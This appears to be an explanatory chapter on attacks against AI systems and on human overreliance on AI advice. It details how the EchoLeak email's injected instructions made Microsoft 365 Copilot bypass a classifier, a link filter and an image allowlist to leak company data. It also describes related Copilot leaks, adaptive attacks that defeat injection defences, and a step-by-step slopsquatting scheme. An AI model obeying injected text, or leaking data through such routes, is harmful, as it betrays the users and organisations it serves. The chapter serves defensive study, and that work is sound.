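Recent experiments on deployed products have had mixed results. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) used several automatic tools to alter malware. Tools trained against EMBER, an open malware classifier, effectively lowered its scores, but the generated files could not consistently evade most of ten leading antivirus products. Some other products on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus programs, were highly vulnerable. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) modified malicious packages of the kind attackers upload to public code libraries, and found that the altered packages easily bypassed the leading research detectors.

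Evidence from actual attacks is much thinner. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched more than 1,600 reports in the AI Incident Database and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues reported finding no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they wrote, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

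*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. It adds that outsiders normally can't see such a detector's parameters or query it, and that the features of network traffic depend on each other too closely for an attacker to change them freely. These are good reasons to expect few gradient attacks on intrusion detectors, but they apply less to antivirus software, which an attacker can buy and take apart.

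In fraud, the rejected buyer who kept returning with new cards and devices used the same low-effort trial and error. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* notes that Vassilev and colleagues include real-world cases of evasion against face recognition systems and phishing detectors.

Simple evasion therefore seems to be routine, at least in phishing, but nobody can reliably estimate how often it happens. The most detailed evidence covers one company's detector in one month of 2022. Incident databases include only attacks that someone notices and reports, and a victim may never notice a successful evasion. Even with the malicious file or page in hand, investigators usually can't tell how the attacker made it. Apruzzese and colleagues hope that digital forensics will eventually help, but they think the only way to be certain for now is to ask the attacker.

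## Instructions hidden in an email to an office assistant

The text that Skylight added to its malware could only raise a score. An assistant built on a language model can also carry out instructions in the text it reads, so an outsider whose text it reads may be able to control what it does. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in a document, email or web page that the model reads while working for someone else.

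EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions and drafts text inside Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. Researchers at the startup Aim Security found that a single email to an employee could make Copilot send confidential company data to the attacker, even if the employee never opened the email. They told Microsoft in January 2025 and published the flaw on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed it. It is listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

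### How an unopened email could leak company data

Copilot's model did not learn a company's private files in training. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the mailbox, chats and files that the employee can open, and copies the most relevant passages into the prompt, the text from which the model produces its answer. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. One common method converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, q and d, and ranks the passages by how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

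similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, reports that the discoverers did not know exactly how Copilot ranked passages. But such a ranking measures only whether a passage is on topic, not who wrote it, so an outsider's email about a subject employees often ask about can end up in the prompt beside the company's own documents.

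The model then receives Microsoft's instructions, the employee's question, the internal documents and the outsider's email as one run of text. It cannot reliably separate instructions from data. The instructions in Aim's email made it pick out sensitive information from the rest of the prompt.

Copilot could not send emails by itself, so the attacker still needed a way to get the data out. Copilot's answers could include images, and a browser loads an image automatically by requesting a web address. If the address contains confidential data, the request sends that data to whoever runs the server.

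Microsoft had a safeguard against each part of the attack. A classifier looked for injected instructions but missed the email's because they read like a request to the human recipient. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it did not recognize every way of writing a link. A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one of the approved Microsoft services could pass the image request on to an outside server.

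Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question, and Copilot had to retrieve the email in response (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). The leak would then have looked like a broken image.

The programmer Willison (2025) calls the combination that allows this theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Willison also notes that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products, although those attacks sent the data out when someone clicked a link.

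### Severity, repair and the search for victims

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public copy of the vulnerability record, lists two severity scores out of 10: 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores reflect an attack that is easy to carry out over the internet without an account and that seriously breaches confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher because it also reflects a small loss of integrity and the assumption that the damage spreads beyond the faulty component.

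Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that the company first attempted a fix in April and found more problems in May. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss thought five months was a very long time to fix a flaw like this, and attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty.

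Nobody has reported a real attack using EchoLeak. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and CISA's entry of 14 June 2025 lists exploitation as "none". A lack of user complaints would be weak evidence that no attack occurred, since a victim would have seen only a broken image. Microsoft's statement is stronger evidence because the company runs the service and may have been able to check its records.

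### Between poisoning and evasion

An assistant with retrieval can be written as a function:

answer = f(θ, p, q, retrieve(q, R))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, p for the developer's instructions, q for the user's question and R for the store of documents that the assistant searches. Data poisoning changes θ through the training data. The EchoLeak email was a test-time attack because it did not change θ but added one document to R, and that document reached the model as part of its input.

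Hiding instructions in an email resembles evasion because the attacker writes an input that makes a finished model misbehave. One step of EchoLeak was evasion in the strict sense, since the email got Microsoft's classifier to label an attack as harmless. But fooling a classifier only produces a wrong label, whereas an attacker who injects an instruction can request anything the assistant can write or do. The possible damage therefore grows with each ability the developer gives the assistant.

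The attacker also needs no gradient and can write the injected email in ordinary sentences, because the email doesn't have to resemble an original, as an altered image does, or still work as a program, as altered malware does.

Detection is also harder because the correct label depends on who sent the text and who received it. A stop sign with stickers on it is still a stop sign, no matter who put them there. But "Please gather the confidential project files" is a normal request when a manager sends it to an employee and an attack when a stranger emails it to an AI assistant. A classifier given only the text cannot tell the two apart.

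Attacks through a document store are often called retrieval poisoning, but by the definitions used here they are test-time attacks. The planted document affects only the questions that retrieve it, and deleting it ends the attack at once, without retraining. These attacks do share some features with poisoning. The document stays in place after the attacker has gone, and in a shared store it can affect every user whose question retrieves it. The question works rather like the trigger of a backdoor, except that an innocent user supplies it.

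The classification affects which defences make sense. Controlling who can add text helps against both poisoning and retrieval attacks, but inspecting the training data or searching the model's weights for a trigger would not have found the EchoLeak email. The false articles that chatbots retrieve from the Pravda network are also retrieval attacks, although they mislead through their content and need not contain instructions. If a company later trained a model on its stored emails, the same planted message could also poison the training data.

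### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Microsoft's classifier was one of many attempts to stop prompt injection by recognizing it or by making the model resist it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences with attacks adapted to each one. Ten of the defences were aimed at prompt injection and two at jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to produce content its developer forbids. Most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

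For eight of the defences, the team used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a test environment in which an agent does office tasks, such as managing emails and calendars, while some of the data it reads contains injected instructions:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart and ignore instructions in it | Above 95% |
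| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

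AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Many designers of image defences had made the same mistake years earlier by testing only against fixed attacks.

The team also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On some of the same tasks, the team's automated attack succeeded 69% of the time.

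Most individual attempts in the contest failed, partly because an attempt counted only if the agent also finished the user's own task. No more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded against MELON on any of the six models, while success rates against PromptGuard ranged from 1.0% to 23.8%. But low odds per attempt offer little protection from someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

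These are worst-case results, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power and, against detectors, access to the score after each attempt. A stranger who emails a company gets no such feedback, but can often buy the same assistant and practise on a private account, much as Skylight tested files on its own copy of Cylance. The team considers detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, but found that even several together did not stop adaptive ones.

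### Limiting what the assistant can do

All twelve defences leave the model free to act if an injection gets through. The alternative is to assume that some injections will get through and to limit what they can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle more or less strictly.

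The strictest design lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. A customer-service assistant built this way could safely look up a link to an order, but it could not read the order and answer a question about it.

A more flexible design makes the model commit to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss at a known address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a third step or change the recipient, though it can still change the email's contents.

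Separation of privileges divides the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. To forward a phone number from an outsider's message, for example, they would proceed as follows:

1. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the number.
2. Ordinary software stores the result under a label, such as VAR1.
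3. The privileged model writes the command "send VAR1 to the user's assistant" without seeing what VAR1 contains.
4. The software puts in the real value and sends the message.

The privileged model never reads the outsider's text, so it cannot obey instructions in it. The number itself could still be false. CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, extends this idea by having the privileged model write a complete program for the task, which then calls the tools and the quarantined models.

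A fixed plan alone would not have prevented EchoLeak, because answering was part of the plan and the stolen data left Copilot in the answer. Copilot would also have had to process outside emails separately from internal documents or block images that load from other servers. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from some Copilot answers, though Copilot then sometimes ignores relevant information.

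These designs generally make an assistant less useful. To fix a bug, an agent, like a programmer, has to run the code, read the error and then decide what to try next. If it must plan everything before it reads the error, it will often plan badly. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports that designs which separate privileges often severely reduce usefulness and need separate engineering for each kind of task.

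Hu and colleagues' own design relaxes the separation. One agent reads the untrusted text and may pass only short hints to a second agent, which can act but never sees the text. In tests on programming and office tasks, they found that this stopped the injections while keeping the agents highly useful. The design's security depends on their observation that injections need to be fairly long to work on the strongest current models. A short injection that worked could defeat it, so the design also runs a detector on each hint.

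Other systems check each action before the agent takes it. Progent applies fixed rules about which tools an agent may use and how. It cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Task Shield checks whether each action serves the user's goal. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites an attack success rate of 2.07% for Task Shield. Agents using it completed 69.79% of their users' tasks.

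AgentDojo's built-in attacks are fixed, so neither figure shows how the system would perform against an attacker who adapts. A fixed rule helps against such an attacker because no wording can make a program send mail to a forbidden address, but the attacker could still misuse whatever the rules permit. A low success rate can also mean that the agent lacked the tools to carry out the attack, and *Separation of Duties* cites a replication study that recommends that tests report this.

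A developer can instead have the assistant ask the user to approve every sensitive action. This keeps the assistant flexible, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. This defence against prompt injection therefore depends on users avoiding overreliance.

### Further leaks from Copilot in 2026

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026. The same research team found them, having joined Cato Networks when Cato bought Aim. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each leak began with an email the employee never opened. Microsoft's defences against injection blocked none of them.

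The leaks differed in how the data got out. One used images again, this time through Microsoft's Bing service. Another used links in documents that Copilot had created, and the third used Copilot's ability to run code, which was supposed to have no network access. Microsoft rated the third critical, with a score of 8.6. The team reported all three between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers, but its researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

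The EchoLeak fix closed one route for leaking data, but features such as writing files and running code provided others. A company that blocks these routes one at a time has to find each new one before an attacker does. Keeping outside text away from private data would address all three ReLeak attacks, but it would also stop Copilot from answering questions that need both.

Two other Copilot flaws from 2026 did not depend on email. CoSnitch used malicious links and planted false entries in Copilot's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Such an entry can outlast the conversation that created it, as a document in a retrieval store can. According to The Next Web, SearchLeak required the victim to click a link that opened Copilot's search with the attacker's instructions already entered as the question. Microsoft has fixed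 both flaws. A design that separates privileges might not have stopped SearchLeak, because that design trusts the user's request, which in this case the attacker had written.

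## Doctors who follow wrong AI advice

An assistant that asks its user to approve every risky action is only as safe as the user's judgement. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished between the use, misuse and disuse of automation. Use means choosing to switch automation on or off. Misuse, now called overreliance, means relying on automation so much that people monitor it poorly or make bad decisions by following it. Disuse, now called underreliance, means neglecting automation that would help, often because it has raised too many false alarms.

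Much of the recent evidence on both comes from medicine, where researchers can give doctors cases with known answers and control whether the advice is right.

### Missed events and wrong instructions in a simulated cockpit

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes two kinds of error that automation can cause. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

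To measure both, Skitka had 80 students fly simulated flights on a computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching several gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

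Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. One student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events compared with 83.7 for those without it, because they did much better when its advice was right. They also underestimated its accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. People can therefore rely too much on an aid even when they underestimate its accuracy, and warning them that it is fallible may not be enough to make them check it.

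### Radiologists given the wrong category

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is the standard scale for describing breast images, and the category helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

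| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had more than 15 years of practice on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience helped, but even these radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A smaller experiment with nine readers, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a larger difference between experience levels. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm on a brain scan, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the very experienced readers' share stayed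 at 63.3%.

Dratsch and colleagues did not test the radiologists without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so some of the drop could have another cause. For example, the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder.

### How often can the AI be wrong before it does harm?

Let r be a reader's accuracy when the advice is right, w the accuracy when it is wrong, and e the share of cases in which the AI errs. The reader's overall accuracy with the AI is then:

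accuracy with AI = (1 − e)·r + e·w

If the reader's accuracy without AI is u, the advice does neither good nor harm when the two are equal, which happens at an error rate of:

e* = (r − u) / (r − w)

If the AI's error rate is above the break-even rate e*, the reader would do better alone. Dratsch and colleagues measured r and w but not u, so the table below gives e* for three assumed values of u.

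| Assumed accuracy without AI | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 38% | 61% |
| 70% | 16% | 20% | 33% |
| 75% | 8% | 11% | 20% |

Experienced readers resist wrong advice better, but they probably also have less to gain from right advice. If an inexperienced reader is 60% accurate alone and a very experienced one 75%, the AI can be wrong in 33% of cases before it lowers the inexperienced reader's accuracy, but in only 20% before it lowers the very experienced reader's.

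In the experiment's main set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. At that rate, the formula gives overall accuracies of 62%, 64% and 71% for the three groups, from least to most experienced. A person who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups scored lower because they rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions and accepted most of the wrong ones.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, although missing a cancer is worse than calling a healthy woman back for more tests. It also assumes that readers would react the same way to a wrong suggestion no matter how often the AI erred. If an AI were wrong only once in 500 cases, readers might check it less, and w would fall. But the AI may tend to fail on images that people also find hard, and then its wrong advice would do less harm than the formula implies.

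AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study in which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The final set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool had missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. These misses are omission errors, like those in Skitka's cockpit study.

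Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers paid slightly less attention to these images. They fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, for an average of 0.54 seconds each time instead of 0.56. These small differences probably explain only part of the drop. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and discounted it because the tool had not marked it.

False alarms did not have the same effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy images that the tool had wrongly marked, compared with 21% without the tool. The tool gave each mark a score, and low scores may have reassured readers. In one example, six of ten readers wrongly flagged a healthy image on their own, but two did after seeing that the tool's marks scored 35% and 10%.

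### Physicians and a language model's mistakes

A language model can recommend a wrong diagnosis and justify it fluently. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how doctors respond to such errors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

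The physicians did not have to look at the recommendations, but about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician. Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

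Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the other half, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. An attacker could exploit this deference, but an ordinary model error would also mislead these doctors.

The trial compared flawed advice with good advice, so it does not show how the physicians would have performed without any advice. The flawed advice contained errors in half of the cases, far more than a doctor would tolerate for long in practice.

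### Does working with AI erode a doctor's skill?

If years of working with AI made doctors less skilled, they could no longer find some errors, even when told to check more carefully.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI before and after doctors had become used to it.

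In the three months before, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result. All the doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study was observational, however, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, which let the centres see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4%. A change in patients or workload could have lowered both later figures, although the gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be chance. Zhou (2025), in the American College of Gastroenterology review *Artificial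 Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

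| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group's performance changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the trial's margin of error (a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.76 to 1.12) excludes a fall as large as the Polish one (odds ratio 0.69). The two studies used different AI systems and counted different growths, so the comparison is rough. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), which analysed 4,712 patients at one centre over three years, also found no decline in adenoma detection during examinations without AI.

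The evidence that using AI erodes doctors' skill at colonoscopy is therefore still weak. But the Norwegian trial only included doctors who had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, the single-centre study excluded novices, and the Polish doctors were veterans. None of these studies can show what happens to doctors who use AI from their first day of training.

### Trials in which AI helped, and good advice that doctors ignored

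The experiments with planted errors measure what happens when AI advice is wrong, not whether AI helps overall, which also depends on how often it is wrong. The Swedish MASAI trial tested the overall effect in routine breast screening with about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

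In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the AI also marked suspicious findings, as Lund University explains. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives these results:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
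| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appear between screenings are an important test because they include those that both the AI and the radiologist missed. The lower figure for these cancers with AI could be due to chance, but the data make an increase of more than 18% unlikely. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

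These results are compatible with the Nottingham study. Radiologists in MASAI may well have overlooked some cancers because the AI gave a low score. But only a few women in every 1,000 have cancer at screening, and the AI misses only some of those cancers, whereas it had missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 Nottingham cases. Because such misses make up so few screening cases, the AI can help radiologists find more cancers than it causes them to overlook.

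Doctors also ignore good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. According to Sánchez, these physicians scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The physicians gained little from GPT-4 even though it scored 92% on its own, perhaps partly because some of them asked it poor questions.

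To see how often people and AI work well together, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 100 experiments from many fields. They expressed each result as Hedges' g:

g = J · (m₁ − m₂) / s

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average scores of the two groups, s is their pooled standard deviation, and J is a small-sample correction factor slightly below 1. On a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of about 10 points.

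People working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone (effect size g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People sometimes overruled the AI when it was right and followed it when it was wrong.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Neither result separates overreliance from underreliance, since either would lower the combined score.

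### Why agreement with the AI is a poor measure

A hospital might monitor reliance by recording how often its doctors agree with the AI. That number mixes two rates that should be far apart, the share of right advice that doctors accept and the share of wrong advice that they accept. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, each case has two possible answers, and three doctors use it:

| Doctor | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
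|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| B | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| C | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 80% |

Doctors B and C agree with the AI equally often, but B catches 80% of its errors and C only 12.5%. Doctor A always agrees with the AI and is still more accurate than C. A campaign to make doctors "more critical" could make a doctor like A perform like C as easily as like B, and the agreement rate would be the same either way.

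A better measure uses only cases where the AI is wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, counts a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. But some of these trainees might have made the same mistake without the AI. To rule this out, researchers can record each person's answer before and after the advice. Overreliance is then the share of people who switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and underreliance is the share who keep a wrong answer after right advice. Asking for an answer first can change how people treat the advice, so this method may understate how much they would rely on it in normal work.

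In everyday practice, nobody knows at the time which AI advice is wrong. To measure how often its doctors follow wrong advice, a hospital would have to wait for follow-up results or mix in cases with known answers.

### What the remedies achieve and cost

According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested showing users the AI's confidence level, teaching them how it reaches its results, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Researchers have since tested versions of these ideas, with mixed results.

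Explaining the AI's output is a popular way to try to reduce overreliance. *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from an AI that explained its output than from one that did not. But this was an exploratory comparison between different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways. It also measured average performance, which can rise even if people catch no more of the AI's errors. Explanations take time to read, and a language model can write a convincing one for a wrong answer.

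The evidence for confidence displays is more direct. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 72 physicians trained in AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had planted errors. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a rating and traffic-light colour based on the average of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

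The trial tested all the parts together, so it does not show which part helped. The hospital must also run three more models for every recommendation. The researchers planted the errors, and other models might spot planted errors more easily than natural ones. If all the models share a misconception, the display will show green beside a wrong answer and may make the doctor even less likely to check it.

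Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Sánchez proposes that doctors form their own hypotheses first. Outside medicine, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach as one of three designs that force people to think before accepting advice. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The method would also save little time in screening, because radiologists would have to read each image fully before seeing the AI's marks.

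Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, possibly because a wrong instruction gives trained people something to check, while nothing prompts them to check when the system misses a problem. The physicians in the 2025 trial had 20 hours of training and still lost 14 points to flawed advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether they would have lost more without training.

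In the same cockpit study, two-person crews missed events and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone, which is a concern for laws that rely on human oversight. In a study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

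Developers can also change the AI instead of the user. Because readers may dismiss a tool's false alarms, Chen's team at Nottingham suggested that vendors prioritize reducing missed cancers. The easiest way is to have the tool mark more findings, but readers took a median of 34 seconds on images with four or more marks and 25 seconds on images with none. If most of the extra marks were false, readers might also learn to ignore them and end up relying on the tool too little instead of too much.

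## Programmers who install software packages that an AI invented

An attacker can profit when a programmer accepts an AI's mistake, whereas usually nobody gains when a doctor accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis. Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that other people publish in online registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The command "pip install" or "npm install", followed by a name, downloads whatever the registry holds under that name, and the package can run code on the programmer's computer as it installs.

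Language models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, describe how an attacker could exploit this:

1. Ask a model many ordinary programming questions and look for names in its answers that are missing from the registry.
2. Publish a malicious package under one of those names.
3. Wait until the model gives the same name to a programmer, or to a coding agent that runs commands itself.
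4. When the programmer or agent installs the package, the attacker's code runs.

The attacker never touches the model, its training data or the programmer's prompt. The model's mistake is nearly harmless until the attacker publishes a package under the invented name, because trying to install a missing package only produces an error message.

*Typosquatting* is an older trick in which attackers register likely misspellings of popular packages. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined "slopsquatting" for the version that uses names invented by AI, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). Slopsquatting costs little. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, notes that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm and that neither registry reviews first uploads. Churilov's search for invented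 names cost about $1,160 in model queries.

### How often models invent packages and repeat the names

Spracklen and colleagues gave 16 models programming questions, some from the website Stack Overflow and some that another model had written from descriptions of popular packages. They collected 2.23 million package names from 576,000 code samples, partly by asking each model which packages its code needed. They counted a name as invented if the package registry did not list it in January 2024. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the names they gave, and open models invented 21.7%.

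An invented name is worth registering only if the model produces it again. The number of victims an attacker can expect from one package is roughly:

expected installations = N · p · a

Here N is the number of times people ask that kind of question, p is the share of answers that contain the name, and a is the share of people or agents who install the package without checking it. If 2,000 people ask, every answer contains the name and 5% of them install the package, the attacker gets 100 installations. If the model invented a new name each time, the attacker would have to register thousands of packages, each of which could be installed by at most one person.

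To estimate how often models repeat an invented name, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Many names are therefore predictable enough for attackers to exploit, although the test repeated identical prompts, and real programmers word their questions differently.

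Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries that November:

| Model | Invented share of packages named | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

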